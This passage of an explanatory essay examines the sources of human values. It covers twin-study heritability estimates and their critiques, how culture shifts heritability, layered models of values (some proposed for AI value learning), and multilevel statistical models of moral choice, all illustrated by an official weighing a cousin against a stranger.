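The difference between the two correlations is therefore half of A, which gives

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the correlation is 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Then A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, C = (2 × 0.25) − 0.45 = 0.05, and E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Genetic differences would account for 40% of the variance, shared surroundings for 5%, and everything else for 55%.

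These figures are imprecise. With 138 identical and 261 fraternal pairs, as in Kandler and colleagues' study, the margin of error for A in this example would be about plus or minus 0.35, so the data would be compatible with a heritability anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75. Careless or inconsistent answers also inflate E. If 29% of the variance in the answers were noise, as it roughly was for the German children, removing it would raise A to 0.56 and C to 0.07, and lower E to 0.37.

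The model also assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If parents send identical twins to the same clubs but let fraternal twins choose, the model will count some of the clubs' influence as genetic. Another assumption is that couples are no more alike than chance would make them, but the German parents resembled each other in how much they valued security, pleasure and excitement. If such couples are also genetically alike, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, and the model underestimates A.

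The simple model also assumes that the effects of different genes add up. For benevolence, the correlations were 0.50 for identical twins and 0.17 for fraternal twins of the same sex, which would make A 0.66 and C −0.16. A share of variance can't be negative, so Kandler and colleagues used a more complex model that allows for genes whose effects depend on one another. Finally, the simple model assumes that genes and surroundings are unrelated and don't change each other's effects. But cautious parents may pass on genes for caution and also choose to live in a quiet village, so genes and surroundings can be related. Giving each source a share is even harder if they also change each other's effects.

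Critics also point out that twin studies give higher estimates of heritability than DNA-based methods do. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares twin estimates of 70% to 80% for height with a DNA-based estimate of 45%, and a twin estimate of 58% for behavioural problems with a DNA-based estimate of 6%. Twin models may overestimate heritability, but DNA-based methods may also miss rare genetic variants, so the gap doesn't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

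### Twin studies of Schwartz's values

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most of the studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. This range makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it excludes estimates too small or imprecise to reach significance. The environment that family members share generally had weaker effects, and the environment specific to each person contributed to every value.

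Kandler and colleagues included parents so they could separate what children inherit genetically from what they learn at home. The table shows their estimates for children aged 7 to 11, as percentages of the variance after correction for measurement error. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Value | Genetic differences | Surroundings that twins share | Overlap between parents' genes and the home they provide | Surroundings that twins don't share |
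|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 55 | 1 | 3 | 41 |
| Conformity | 37 | 15 | 0 | 48 |
| Security | 0 | 24 | 0 | 77 |
| Power | 29 | 24 | 7 | 41 |
| Achievement | 62 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Hedonism | 16 | 17 | 0 | 67 |
| Stimulation | 33 | 13 | 0 | 54 |
| Self-direction | 62 | 1 | 6 | 31 |

Estimates for particular values vary widely, as expected in a study this small, and they also differ between studies. *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam, 2016) studied 174 pairs of seven-year-old twins in Israel. Genetic differences accounted for 29% to 47% of the variance in three of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, but none of the variance in the fourth, openness to change. Among the German children, they accounted for 41% of the variance in where children fell between openness and conservation. The samples are too small to show whether the two countries really differ.

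In the German study, the environmental influence of parents' values accounted for at most 6% of the variance in their children's values, and for none of it in half of the values. Kandler and colleagues concluded that parents and children have similar values mainly because they share genes.

Parents may still matter, since the model detects their influence only through the values they themselves hold. A mother who is not very obedient may want obedient children. If she succeeds with both twins, the model counts her influence as a shared environment unrelated to her own values. If one twin rebels, her influence is counted under surroundings that twins don't share. If she is stricter with children who are restless by temperament, some of her influence counts as genetic, because identical twins are more alike in temperament than fraternal twins and so receive more similar treatment. *Parent–Child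 Value Similarity* (2020) describes four interdependent reasons why parents and children are alike: parents influence children, children influence parents, they share genes, and similar surroundings affect both.

### Are moral foundations heritable?

Proponents of moral foundations theory expect genetic differences to partly explain why some people care more than others about values such as loyalty and purity. In 2016 Kevin Smith and colleagues tested this with Australian twins and found that the foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time. In 2020, *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* said that what was still the only published direct test of heritability had found little evidence of genetic influence on moral judgments about the foundations.

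A reply on the website of Haidt's book The Righteous Mind blamed the questionnaire. Smith and colleagues had improvised a very short one around 2008 and used a better one about two years later. A noisy questionnaire makes all twins look less alike, so if 60% of the variance in answers were noise, a true heritability of 0.40 would appear as 0.16. Noise would also make people's views seem to change when they had merely answered carelessly. The objection is strong for stability, because measuring it requires a good questionnaire on both occasions, but weaker for heritability, which researchers can estimate from the later questionnaire alone.

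In *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, Zakharin and Bates (2022) reached the opposite conclusion, using two twin studies with 2,020 participants. They inferred each moral concern from what several answers had in common, leaving out the errors specific to each answer. This tends to produce higher heritabilities than analysing raw scores. Their first study supported the heritability of two broad groups of concerns, one about individuals and the other about what binds groups together. They did not count it as support for the theory's further prediction that each of the five foundations is genetically distinct.

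Bates has since studied attitudes that bear directly on the official's choice between her cousin and the stranger. According to PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking*, he estimated the heritability of impartial beneficence, the commitment to promoting everyone's well-being without favouring anyone, at 58% among Australian twins. He estimated the heritability of willingness to harm some people for a greater good at 42%. The 58% estimate suggests that genetic differences help explain why some Australians are more impartial than others, but it doesn't mean that 58% of an Australian official's impartiality comes from her genes.

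### When a value needs two causes

Suppose that people become devout only if they are easily moved by music and grow up singing in weekly worship. Suppose too that being easily moved by music is entirely genetic and equally common in families that sing and families that don't. The table shows how the variance in devotion would divide in four imaginary villages.

| Village | Easily moved by music | Raised with singing | Devout | Variance from the disposition | Variance from singing | Variance from their combination |
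|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every family sings | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone has the disposition | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Half have each | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Nearly every family sings | 50% | 90% | 45% | 82% | 9% | 9% |

Suppose people become devout only if they have a genetic disposition and grow up in a family that sings. In a village where every family sings, all the variance in devoutness looks genetic because only the disposition varies, while in a village where everyone has the disposition, it all looks cultural. If half the people in a village had the disposition and singing spread from half of the families to 90% of them, the genetic share would rise from 33% to 82%, although people would still become devout in the same way.

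The thirds can be calculated for the village where each cause applies to half the people. A quarter of the people are devout, so the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. Half of those with the disposition are devout and none of the others are, so the variance between the two groups is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5², or 0.0625, which is a third of the total. The same calculation for singing gives another third, and the remaining third appears only when we consider the two causes together.

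A twin study would not reveal this last third. Twins in the same family either both sing or both don't, so identical twins would have a correlation of 1 in devotion. If fraternal twins correlated at 0.5 in the disposition, they would correlate at about 0.67 in devotion. The formulas then give A = 0.67 and C = 0.33, so A, the genetic share, would include the entire effect of the combination.

Real diseases work in much the same way. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2022), in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, point out that most animals make their own vitamin C using a gene called GLO, which is inactive in humans. Scurvy requires both the inactive gene and a diet with too little vitamin C. Since everyone has the inactive gene, diet explains why some sailors get scurvy and others don't. The reverse is true of phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages children's brains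 if they eat ordinary amounts of protein. Since nearly everyone eats ordinary food, genes explain who suffers the damage, even though a special diet can prevent most of the harm.

### Bricks and mortar

The American geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974). If two men each lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick to decide who contributed more. Genes and surroundings are like the second pair of men, so we can't say how many inches of someone's height come from each.

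Geneticists avoid this absurdity by measuring how much of the variation around a population's average goes with genetic differences and how much with differences in surroundings. Lewontin objected that this replaces the original question with another. In his view, we want to know how each genotype (a person's particular set of genes) would develop in each environment, which he called its norm of reaction. The division of variance depends on which genotypes and environments happen to be common in one population at one time.

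Suppose that bold and timid children value obedience about equally in most schools, but very differently in strict ones. If a government sent every child to a strict school, it would remove the differences in schooling, but children's values might vary more than before. Lewontin used cases like this to show that we can't remove one source's share of the variation and assume the others will stay the same. Even a trait with a heritability of 1 could change completely if the environment changed.

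Behaviour geneticists generally accept that heritability describes a particular population at a particular time, and many defend it on those terms. The question of why Australians now differ in impartiality is about one such population. Lewontin's graphs were also hypothetical. If genes and surroundings have nearly additive effects over the range of conditions in which people live, the shares are a reasonable guide to why those people differ. This defence is sound, but researchers must establish for each value whether the effects are additive, and the simple twin model assumes that they are.

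Some philosophers think even the narrower use of these methods is mistaken. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, grants that genes or environment may be responsible for more of the variation in a population, but argues that the usual division of variance measures this badly. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, also criticises Lewontin for using examples that don't clearly separate statistical effects from measurable factors. A heritability of 0.40 is a statistical effect, so it doesn't identify any gene or explain how one makes a person more obedient.

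### How culture changes heritability

Uchiyama and colleagues add that human surroundings change in partly predictable ways, because people copy useful practices and invent new ones. For example, pale skin raises the risk of skin cancer in sunny countries, but when people adopt sunscreen and hats, skin colour should matter less and the heritability of skin cancer should fall. Tanning salons could have the opposite effect. Uchiyama and colleagues knew of no tests of these predictions.

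In kindergarten, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 among Australian twins but only 0.33 among Swedish and Norwegian twins. A year later it was 0.80 in Australia and 0.79 in Scandinavia. Australian children had compulsory reading lessons in kindergarten, while Scandinavian children started them a year later and until then learned what their parents taught them. The lessons raised heritability by making children's surroundings more alike, so that genetic differences accounted for most of the remaining variation. This happened even though nobody learns to read without being taught or inherits a gene for spelling.

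If values behave like this, the effect of shared surroundings, which was small in Germany, may be larger in a country where neighbouring families follow different religions. Uchiyama and colleagues predict that culturally uniform societies will generally show higher heritability for traits that people can learn from others, unless a shared practice cancels out the effects of genes. There is little evidence to test this, because 94% of the twin pairs studied between 1958 and 2012 came from Western populations.

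Waring, Wood and Xue (2021), in *Culture is Reducing Genetic Heritability and Superseding Genetic Adaptation*, argue that culture is gradually replacing genes as the means by which humans adapt over the long term. The reading scores show that culture can also raise heritability, at least over a few years.

Behaviour geneticists can accept most of this. Kathryn Paige Harden treats changes in heritability as useful information, since a higher heritability of educational attainment may indicate that opportunities have become more equal. Robert Plomin and Sophie von Stumm point out that a person's behaviour and surroundings do not alter their inherited DNA sequence, so a correlation between DNA and behaviour cannot arise because the behaviour changed the DNA. But the strength of the correlation may still depend on culture, as it would for skin cancer.

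The two fields disagree more sharply about why the heritability of IQ in the United States is higher in rich families than in poor ones. Several behaviour geneticists think that wealthy homes give children more chances to pursue activities that suit their abilities, so small genetic differences grow. Uchiyama and colleagues suggest that the schools and homes of poor Americans vary more than those of rich Americans. Evidence from a poor country where everyone has similarly bad schools would help decide between these explanations. Heritability there should be low if children need rich surroundings to develop their abilities, but high if uniform surroundings are enough.

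### Causes that everyone shares

A cause that is the same for everyone adds nothing to the variance, however important it is. Lewontin pointed out that genetic variance in a trait may be small because genes hardly affect it, or because everyone has the same version of the genes that do. An inherited drive to care for one's young could therefore be essential to parental duty and still have a heritability of zero. Similarly, Kandler and colleagues note that parents may teach all children that benevolence matters more than power, which would raise the average importance of benevolence without making children differ from one another.

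Twin studies don't measure the components of values used in this inquiry. Heritability mostly reflects inherited differences in temperament, which belong to the personal component. It misses the needs and emotions that all humans share, which make up most of the embodied component. The share for common surroundings includes religious differences between families but excludes beliefs shared across a whole country. The German study, for instance, could not detect the influence of beliefs and institutions common to all the families in it. The remaining share includes personal experience and reflection, but also chance and any uncorrected measurement error.

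Heritability within a society also cannot explain why that society differs from another. Suppose the village where every family sings has a neighbour where no family does. The two populations have the same genes, but half the people in the singing village are devout and nobody in the other is. Culture accounts for the whole difference between the villages, even though genes account for all the variation within the singing one. In *Values* (2011), Schwartz likewise treats the causes of differences between individuals separately from those of differences between societies.

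If the singing village gave up its singing, children there would no longer become devout, even though devotion had been 100% heritable. We couldn't predict this from the percentages alone, because we would also need to know how singing and temperament together produce devotion.

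## Which layered models of value sources have been proposed?

Layered models try to describe how the sources of human values work together. Some come from psychologists, and others from researchers who need an account of human values so that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can respect them. Most of the models are proposals that nobody has tested as a whole, and none has a separate layer for each of the five components used here. They are hard to compare because calling one layer "higher" than another can mean several different things.

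### What makes a layer higher?

A higher layer may simply be one that appeared later. Mammals cared for their young long before governments used exams to choose officials, so a model that ordered an official's values by age would put care at the bottom and impartial hiring near the top.

A lower layer may instead cause the layers above it. Causes come before their effects, but a newer layer may still change an older one. Examinations, for example, are recent, yet years of working under them might change how the official feels about favouring her cousin.

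Sometimes "higher" means more general. "Treat people fairly" applies to more situations than "mark the papers without looking at the names". The official may still have learned the narrow rule first and worked out the broad principle from it.

Finally, a higher value may have more authority and so prevail when two values conflict. A ban on hiring relatives is narrow and recent, but a court may enforce it against much older and broader customs.

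Psychologists also use the word "hierarchy" loosely. Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, notes that some, such as Abraham Maslow, rank values by priority. Others group them by statistical similarity, as when Schwartz's ten values fall into four broader groups. Rigoli arranges values by abstraction, meaning how far they apply regardless of context.

These meanings are easy to confuse. Even if concern for relatives evolved before impartiality, it doesn't follow that this concern causes the official's decision, applies to more of her life or ought to override the law.

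### Starting from what people inherit

Sarma and Hay, who built on Panksepp's seven emotional systems, informally divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They were concerned with machines that learn what people value by watching their behaviour. Such a machine has to start with some assumptions, and the more accurate these are, the fewer examples it should need and the fewer harmful mistakes it should make. They proposed starting the machine with mammalian values and letting it refine them by analysing literature, films and current events.

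Sarma and Hay's layers are chronological. Humans inherited mammalian drives, thought about how to satisfy them, and over the centuries produced much of what we now call values. They suggest that some disagreements between cultures may therefore be less deep than they seem. They borrow a distinction from negotiation theory between values and positions, which are the particular demands people make to satisfy their values. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes spice and another wants Italian because he likes noodles, they seem to be in conflict, but a Thai restaurant will please them both.

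That works because the two tastes are compatible. Similarly, finding the cousin a good job elsewhere might satisfy both applicants for the official's post. But suppose his parents believe that a niece in office owes her relatives a post, while her colleagues believe that no official should ever favour a relative. The parents and colleagues disagree about what people owe one another, and another job for the cousin would not settle that.

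The division also mixes motives (mammalian values) with an ability (cognition) and a process (cultural evolution). It doesn't separate what parents teach from what courts enforce, and it has no layer for differences between individuals.

Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, proposed another division, which they called "possible (non-exclusive)". The bottom layer is the reward systems that all mammals share. The middle layer is reward systems that humans have elaborated in their own way, for example in family membership, group affiliation, storytelling and gift-giving. The top layer is what people have produced by deliberating about their values, probably passed on through culture.

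In the first version, the official's loyalty to her cousin would be partly mammalian and partly cultural, but in the second it fits most naturally in the middle layer. Her loyalty is the same in both, so the boundaries between layers must depend partly on what a researcher finds convenient. Sarma and colleagues also warn that many findings in biology and psychology have been hard to reproduce, and they started a project to choose studies worth replicating. The failed attempts to confirm that babies prefer helpers show why reproducibility matters for any model that relies on inherited values.

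Dearnaley (2025), in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, also wants to tell an AI what to learn, but goes further by defining human values as humans' evolved preferences about outcomes. These include what people want for themselves and their kin, and the compromises that let groups function. For example, a person may want all the money in every bank in town but accept that most of it belongs to other people, who would punish a thief. In the official's case, the preference for kin favours the cousin, while the compromises may favour the stranger.

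In Dearnaley's view, evolved preferences form what mathematicians call a partial order: they rank some outcomes clearly, such as human survival over extinction, but leave many others unranked. Societies settle some questions differently according to their circumstances, such as how to balance individual rights against group cohesion. The definition mostly gives no answer where people disagree, so the official probably can't use it to decide whom to hire.

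The definition also seems to leave out much of what people ordinarily call values, such as a preference for competitive examinations, which nobody evolved. Dearnaley could reply that a belief in examinations applies an evolved sense of fairness to a new situation. But if every learned conviction can count as an application of something evolved, we can no longer use the definition to identify which values come from evolution. The evidence is also thin. Dearnaley concedes that much of evolutionary psychology currently consists of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", which are easier to invent than to test.

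One reader objected that evolved values would favour one's own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The essay's answer is that people evolved to treat members of their own society fairly, and that a worldwide trading economy makes everyone a member. But people differ greatly in whom they count as members. The cousin's parents may count the family, while the examination board counts every citizen. An evolved sense of fairness within the group could support either view.

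### One inherited rule, different values

When the same reader pointed out how often people's values conflict, Dearnaley suggested that some of the differences might themselves be inherited. If natural selection has made people consistently care more about cohesion when they grow up in a society that seems threatened, then they inherit a conditional rule for how much weight to give cohesion.

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides called differences of this kind evoked culture. They imagined jukeboxes that all contain the same songs and are set to play different ones depending on the place and time. The jukeboxes in one city would all play the same song, and those in another city a different one, without any copying between them. Transmitted culture, by contrast, requires people to learn from each other.

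Evoked culture belongs to the embodied component rather than to culture in the sense used here, because people don't acquire it from each other. An observer comparing two countries could easily mistake it for a difference in teaching. Officials' favouritism in a weak state could be an example. A model that attributes whatever is universal to biology and whatever varies to culture can't represent evoked culture.

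In *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures*, Michele Gelfand and colleagues (2011) asked people in 33 countries whether their country had many norms that everyone was supposed to follow, and whether others strongly disapproved of those who broke them. Norms tended to be stricter in countries that had faced dense population, scarce food, disease, natural disasters or conflict with their neighbours, as we would expect if danger evokes strictness. There were exceptions, such as Israel, where people reported fairly loose norms despite a history of war.

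The correlation doesn't establish that the response is inherited. People in danger may work out that they need discipline and make stricter rules, or societies that happened to have strict rules may have survived more often and passed them on. Some of the threats were also very old. For example, countries that were densely populated in 1500 tended to have stricter norms. Unless the crowding has lasted, it must have affected people today through something other than their own childhoods, and norms passed down through generations are the obvious candidate.

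Separating the two explanations would require cases where the danger people grew up with differs from what the adults around them taught.

| Situation | If danger in childhood evokes strictness | If people learn strictness from others |
|---|---|---|
| Children grow up in danger among tolerant adults | They become stricter than their parents | They stay about as tolerant as their parents |
| Children grow up in safety among strict adults | They become more tolerant than their parents | They stay about as strict as their parents |

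Even these cases would not fully separate the possible causes, because frightened parents may start teaching obedience. Comparing 33 countries also raises the same problem as the kinship studies, because neighbouring countries tend to be similar.

### From rewards to principles

Danger can change how much weight people give a value, but a conditional rule alone doesn't explain how someone comes to care about something as abstract as impartiality. Rigoli proposes a mechanism for this. The bottom layer of his model consists of basic values, which are experiences that feel good or bad without any learning. They include food, pain, protection, the esteem of others, and distress at another person's suffering. Rigoli regards them as largely innate and nearly universal.

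Contextual values form the middle layer. People acquire them because they predict basic values in a particular setting. Animals that learn to associate a token with food, for example, will work for the token even when the work never brings them food. Ultimate values form the top layer and are aims that people pursue in every setting. Rigoli's example is Alexander the Great, whose ultimate value might have been conquest. This required charging the enemy in battle and holding a parade in a captured city, and both brought him admiration.

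According to Rigoli, the brain chooses an ultimate value by estimating which of the available aims best leads to basic rewards across all the settings a person expects to face. This happens outside awareness, and the person simply feels a desire to pursue the aim. If no aim has an advantage at the start, the calculation is

probability of choosing an aim = average chance of reward under that aim ÷ sum of the average chances under all the aims

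The brain then selects the aim most likely to bring a rewarding outcome. Suppose the official spends half her time at the office and half among relatives, and can adopt either loyalty to kin or impartiality as her ultimate value. The table gives invented probabilities of a rewarding outcome for each aim, in a country where nobody punishes nepotism and in one where courts do.

| | Loyalty, no punishment | Impartiality, no punishment | Loyalty, punishment | Impartiality, punishment |
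|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the office | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Among relatives | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Probability | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

She adopts loyalty in the first country and impartiality in the second, although her basic values and her relatives are the same in both. Rigoli explains disagreement between societies in the same way. People share their basic values, but the physical environment, available technology and social structure determine which aims serve those values best.

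Once she has adopted an aim, she pursues it for its own sake. In the second country she would be impartial even among relatives, where loyalty would serve her better. Rigoli suggests that humans evolved to choose this way because it saves effort. Someone who follows the rule "do not lie" doesn't have to work out the consequences of each lie, and loses little if the rule usually serves them well.

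If Rigoli is right, institutions can create values by changing which aims are rewarded. His model would also explain why East Germans could go on favouring redistribution after the system that rewarded this view had gone. Rigoli suggests that childhood and adolescence may be critical periods for learning ultimate values, and that people become more open to new ones when several aims seem about equally good. But he leaves the learning process itself to later research, so we can't use the model to predict whether or when the official would drop impartiality once the courts stopped punishing nepotism.

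Rigoli allows for temptation. A man whose ultimate value is his family may still drink when he sees alcohol, because a strong cue makes one setting dominate the calculation. Suppose meeting her cousin makes the official in the second country think only about life among her relatives. The probability of loyalty then rises from 0.42 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64, and she hires him. Rigoli uses the same idea to explain why people who normally refuse to kill one person to save others may agree when the number saved is large.

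Rigoli acknowledges that the model makes some strong simplifications. It treats every experience as either reward or punishment and assumes that a person has only one ultimate value at a time. He suggests that several values might influence behaviour together, each in proportion to its probability, which seems more realistic for someone torn between her cousin and a stranger.

The bottom layer is also a problem because Rigoli counts esteem as a basic value, but what wins esteem depends on what other people already value. The official's relatives admire loyalty and her colleagues admire impartiality, so the rewards that are supposed to explain her values depend on their values. The model can show how one person adapts to a society's values, but explaining how those values arose would require following many people as they influence one another.

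Some researchers who compare brains with AI systems give language a larger role. They propose that a child hears words such as "fair", "decent" and "corrupt" thousands of times and learns which ones go together. Praise and blame then attach good or bad feelings to these concepts, and the feelings spread to related ones. This is how a person might come to care about impartiality, which no sense organ can detect. When people are fed and safe, their inherited rewards guide them less, so they rely more on what their culture has taught them they should do.

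This account is speculative, but it explains why a conversation or a book can change someone's values without any change in their circumstances. Critics reply that some inherited drives, such as the desire for status, remain strong in people who are comfortable and may determine which principles those people adopt. People may also repeat the values that are easiest to pass on rather than those they care about most.

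### Countries, organisations and persons

In Schwartz's 2014 model, ecology and history shape a society's culture, culture shapes its institutions, and institutions shape individuals. Effects also run in the opposite direction, but he thinks they are weaker. For example, a history of insecurity might lead a society to emphasise family loyalty. Lawmakers would then tolerate nepotism, and the official would grow up expecting to help her cousin. If enough officials refused to favour relatives, they might eventually change the civil service, and perhaps the culture too.

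Individuals in the same society can still disagree, because they respond differently to the same pressures. But institutions could also produce the averages from which Schwartz infers a culture, as the evidence from the two Chinese state farms suggests. To decide whether institutions affect culture less than culture affects institutions, researchers would have to measure both effects, which they can't do with correlations between countries.

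*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews how to align semi-autonomous AI systems with human values. It organises values by whom they apply to, with universal values at the top, followed by those of nations, industries and cultures, and then those of particular organisations. Higher levels guide and constrain lower ones. A general-purpose program might need to respect only universal values, while one used by a single hospital would also have to follow national law, medical standards and the hospital's own policies.

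Zeng and colleagues recommend securing legal compliance, equality and privacy in a program that screens job applicants before trying to improve its choice of candidates. They cite a system that discriminated against women, which Amazon eventually abandoned. In that case this order helps, because the law forbids such discrimination.

The official's dilemma is harder to place. Zeng and colleagues draw on both Schwartz's ten values and moral foundations theory for their universal level, and moral foundations theory includes loyalty as well as fairness. The conflict between her cousin and the stranger therefore exists within that level, and a rule that higher levels constrain lower ones can't resolve it. Values can also conflict between levels, as when a government demands transparency and an organisation wants privacy. Zeng and colleagues also describe human values as elastic and dependent on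 context, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed order of levels.

Their model is also mainly about which values apply to a system, and much less about where people's values come from. An official may put national law above office policy without having learned to respect the law first. The survey deliberately leaves out individual values, so it can't account for an official who decides on reflection that both the law and her office are wrong.

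### The official's five components

All five components may affect the official's choice, but it is often hard to say where one ends and another begins.

Suppose she feels a rush of warmth when she sees her cousin's name among the applicants. It is unclear whether this feeling belongs to the embodied component. It is a bodily response, and people everywhere need companions, but needing company is different from needing this cousin's company. Food raises the same difficulty, because her mouth can water from hunger, which is a need, or from a fondness for chilli, which is a learned taste.

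To find out what her warmth depends on, we could compare her feelings for a blood relative she has never met with her feelings for an unrelated boy who grew up in her house. If she felt closer to the boy, familiarity would matter more than blood. Her attachment still might not be cultural, because humans may have evolved to treat anyone who shares their childhood home as kin, which would be another conditional rule.

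She may also have learned to share with her cousin at seven, when her mother began to insist on it and she was getting better at giving things up. The boundary between maturation and teaching would be unclear even if we knew what each had contributed. Suppose parents in every society teach their children to put family first. Every child would acquire the value while growing up, which suggests the developmental component, but from other people's beliefs, which suggests the cultural one. Where we put a value depends partly on whether we emphasise how widely it occurs or how people acquire it.

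The boundary between culture and institutions is hard to draw because unwritten rules can carry sanctions. Suppose a manager is deciding whether to hire her cousin, whose father paid for her schooling. If she rejects him, the family may stop speaking to her. This obligation is unwritten, but relatives enforce it, so it is part of a kinship institution. Her office may also have a written ban on nepotism that everyone ignores. The ban is an institution on paper, but if it affects her at all, it may do so only as a statement of what her society claims to value.

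A government can abolish a fine without changing anyone's opinion of nepotism, which makes it possible to see what survives without the sanction. This test is much harder to run on her relatives' disapproval, because it both punishes her and expresses what they believe. If they stopped disapproving, they would probably have changed their minds about what she owes them, so the custom and the sanction would disappear together.

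Finally, she may decide that public jobs are not hers to give away. She may have reached this seemingly personal choice by asking what would happen if every official hired relatives, a way of arguing that she learned at school. Her conclusion can depend on her upbringing and still be the result of reflection. If a sister with the same parents and schooling would hire the cousin, something must differ between them, but it might be temperament or an accident of experience rather than anything either of them chose.

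We can learn more by asking which changes would alter her decision than by trying to divide it into five percentages. We can't expect such a division to work, because sources can depend on one another, as singing and temperament did. Her office could remove the names from the applications, so that she no longer knew which was her cousin's. It could keep her decision secret from her family, or guarantee that she would not lose her job for favouring him. A friend could show her that she had condemned another official for doing the same thing. Each change affects mainly one or two of the suspected sources, but its effect may depend on the others. For example, removing the names might make a great deal of difference, but only once she no longer fears dismissal.

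## How does a statistical model separate shared, group and personal values?

Some layered models are multilevel statistical models that researchers can fit to people's choices. These models estimate the values of individuals and their groups together, treating each person's values as a variation on those of their group. Researchers can use them to estimate someone's values well from very few answers. But the models classify values by where they appear (in one person, in a group or in everyone sampled), which may not be where those values come from.

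### From a dilemma to a choice

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a model of this kind for the Moral Machine, the website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should kill. The website has twenty characters, such as a girl or a female doctor, and other details such as whether pedestrians are crossing on a red light. Kim and colleagues first redescribed these with 18 more abstract features, such as being old, female or non-human, and for each outcome counted how many of the survivors had each feature.

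In the model, every person attaches a weight to each feature. To calculate an outcome's utility, meaning its overall value to that person, the model multiplies each feature's count by its weight and adds the results. The table gives a simplified example with invented weights.

| Feature of the survivors | Weight | Number if the car swerves | Number if it stays on course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
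| Young | 0.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Crossing legally | 0.3 | 0 | 3 |
| Utility | | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A logistic function then turns the difference in utility into a probability:

probability of swerving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(utility of swerving − utility of staying))

Here the difference is 0.2, so this person has a 55% chance of choosing to swerve. If she gave youth a weight of only 0.4, the utility of swerving would fall to 1.8 and the probability to 35%. The function gives a probability because people don't always choose the outcome with the higher utility, especially when the two utilities are close.

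Finally, the model treats personal weights as draws from a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the group's weights:

personal weights ~ Normal(group weights, variation within the group)

The variation within the group includes how much members differ in the weight they give each feature and which weights tend to go together. For example, if people who give infants a high weight usually do the same for pregnant women, someone's answers about infants help predict their answers about pregnant women.

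Researchers observe only the choices, so they look for the personal weights, group weights and variation that together best explain all of them. Kim and colleagues illustrated this with 1,287 decisions by 99 people in Denmark. They also examined 22,451 decisions by 1,727 Americans and found that people took longer, on average, when the model's predicted probability of swerving was closer to 50%. This suggests that small differences in utility correspond to hard choices, but it does not show whether the weights came from a group.

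### How children might infer a group's norms

Kim and colleagues took the idea from Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), who asked in *Learning a commonsense moral theory* how children learn to weigh one person's interests against another's. One of their examples is nepotism, which some societies regard as corruption, while people in others might ask "what kind of monster hires a stranger instead of his own brother?"

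In their model, a person's concern for others depends on six weighted principles: concern for oneself, kin, one's in-group, all people, those one exchanges favours with, and members of a wider cooperative community. The official would count her cousin under both kin and all people. The stranger would count under all people and perhaps under her in-group.

A child has to infer these weights from what people do. Suppose she watches her aunt give up a day's wages to help a nephew. The aunt may care especially about family, owe the nephew a favour or help anyone who asks. If the aunt later refuses to do the same for a stranger, it becomes less likely that she helps anyone who asks. If several neighbours also put relatives first, the child can infer that each of them gives relatives a high weight and that this is the norm in her group. She can then guess how a neighbour she has never met would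 behave. She can also use the norm to interpret ambiguous acts, and each new act improves her estimate of the norm.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this only in simulations, with 20 artificial agents in two equal groups. The learner mostly saw the choices of relatives and members of its own group. It quickly inferred their weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. The simulations show that this information could be enough to learn a norm, but they don't show that children learn norms this way.

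The simulated learners then set their own weights close to those of the people they cared about, and adjusted them as they formed new attachments. When a quarter of the agents in each generation became attached to someone at random, most of the weight moved to impartial principles within three generations. When attachments followed everyday contact, which was mostly within groups, the change took about ten generations. Personal feelings altered the group's norm in these simulations, so we shouldn't conclude that influence runs only from group to person, even though the equations draw each person's weights from the group's.

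### Estimating one person from a few answers

Suppose a short questionnaire measures how much extra weight officials give their relatives. A score of 0 means a relative's interests count no more than a stranger's, and a score of 1 means they count twice as much. Officials in one country average 0.5, and their true weights have a variance of 0.04. Measurement error adds another 0.03 to the variance of their scores. One official scores 0.9.

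We could take her score at face value, which statisticians call no pooling, or ignore it and assign her the group's average, which they call complete pooling. Partial pooling is a compromise:

estimate = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

reliability = variance between persons ÷ (variance between persons + error variance)

The reliability is 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.03), or about 0.57. Her estimated weight is therefore 0.5 + 0.57 × (0.9 − 0.5), or about 0.73.

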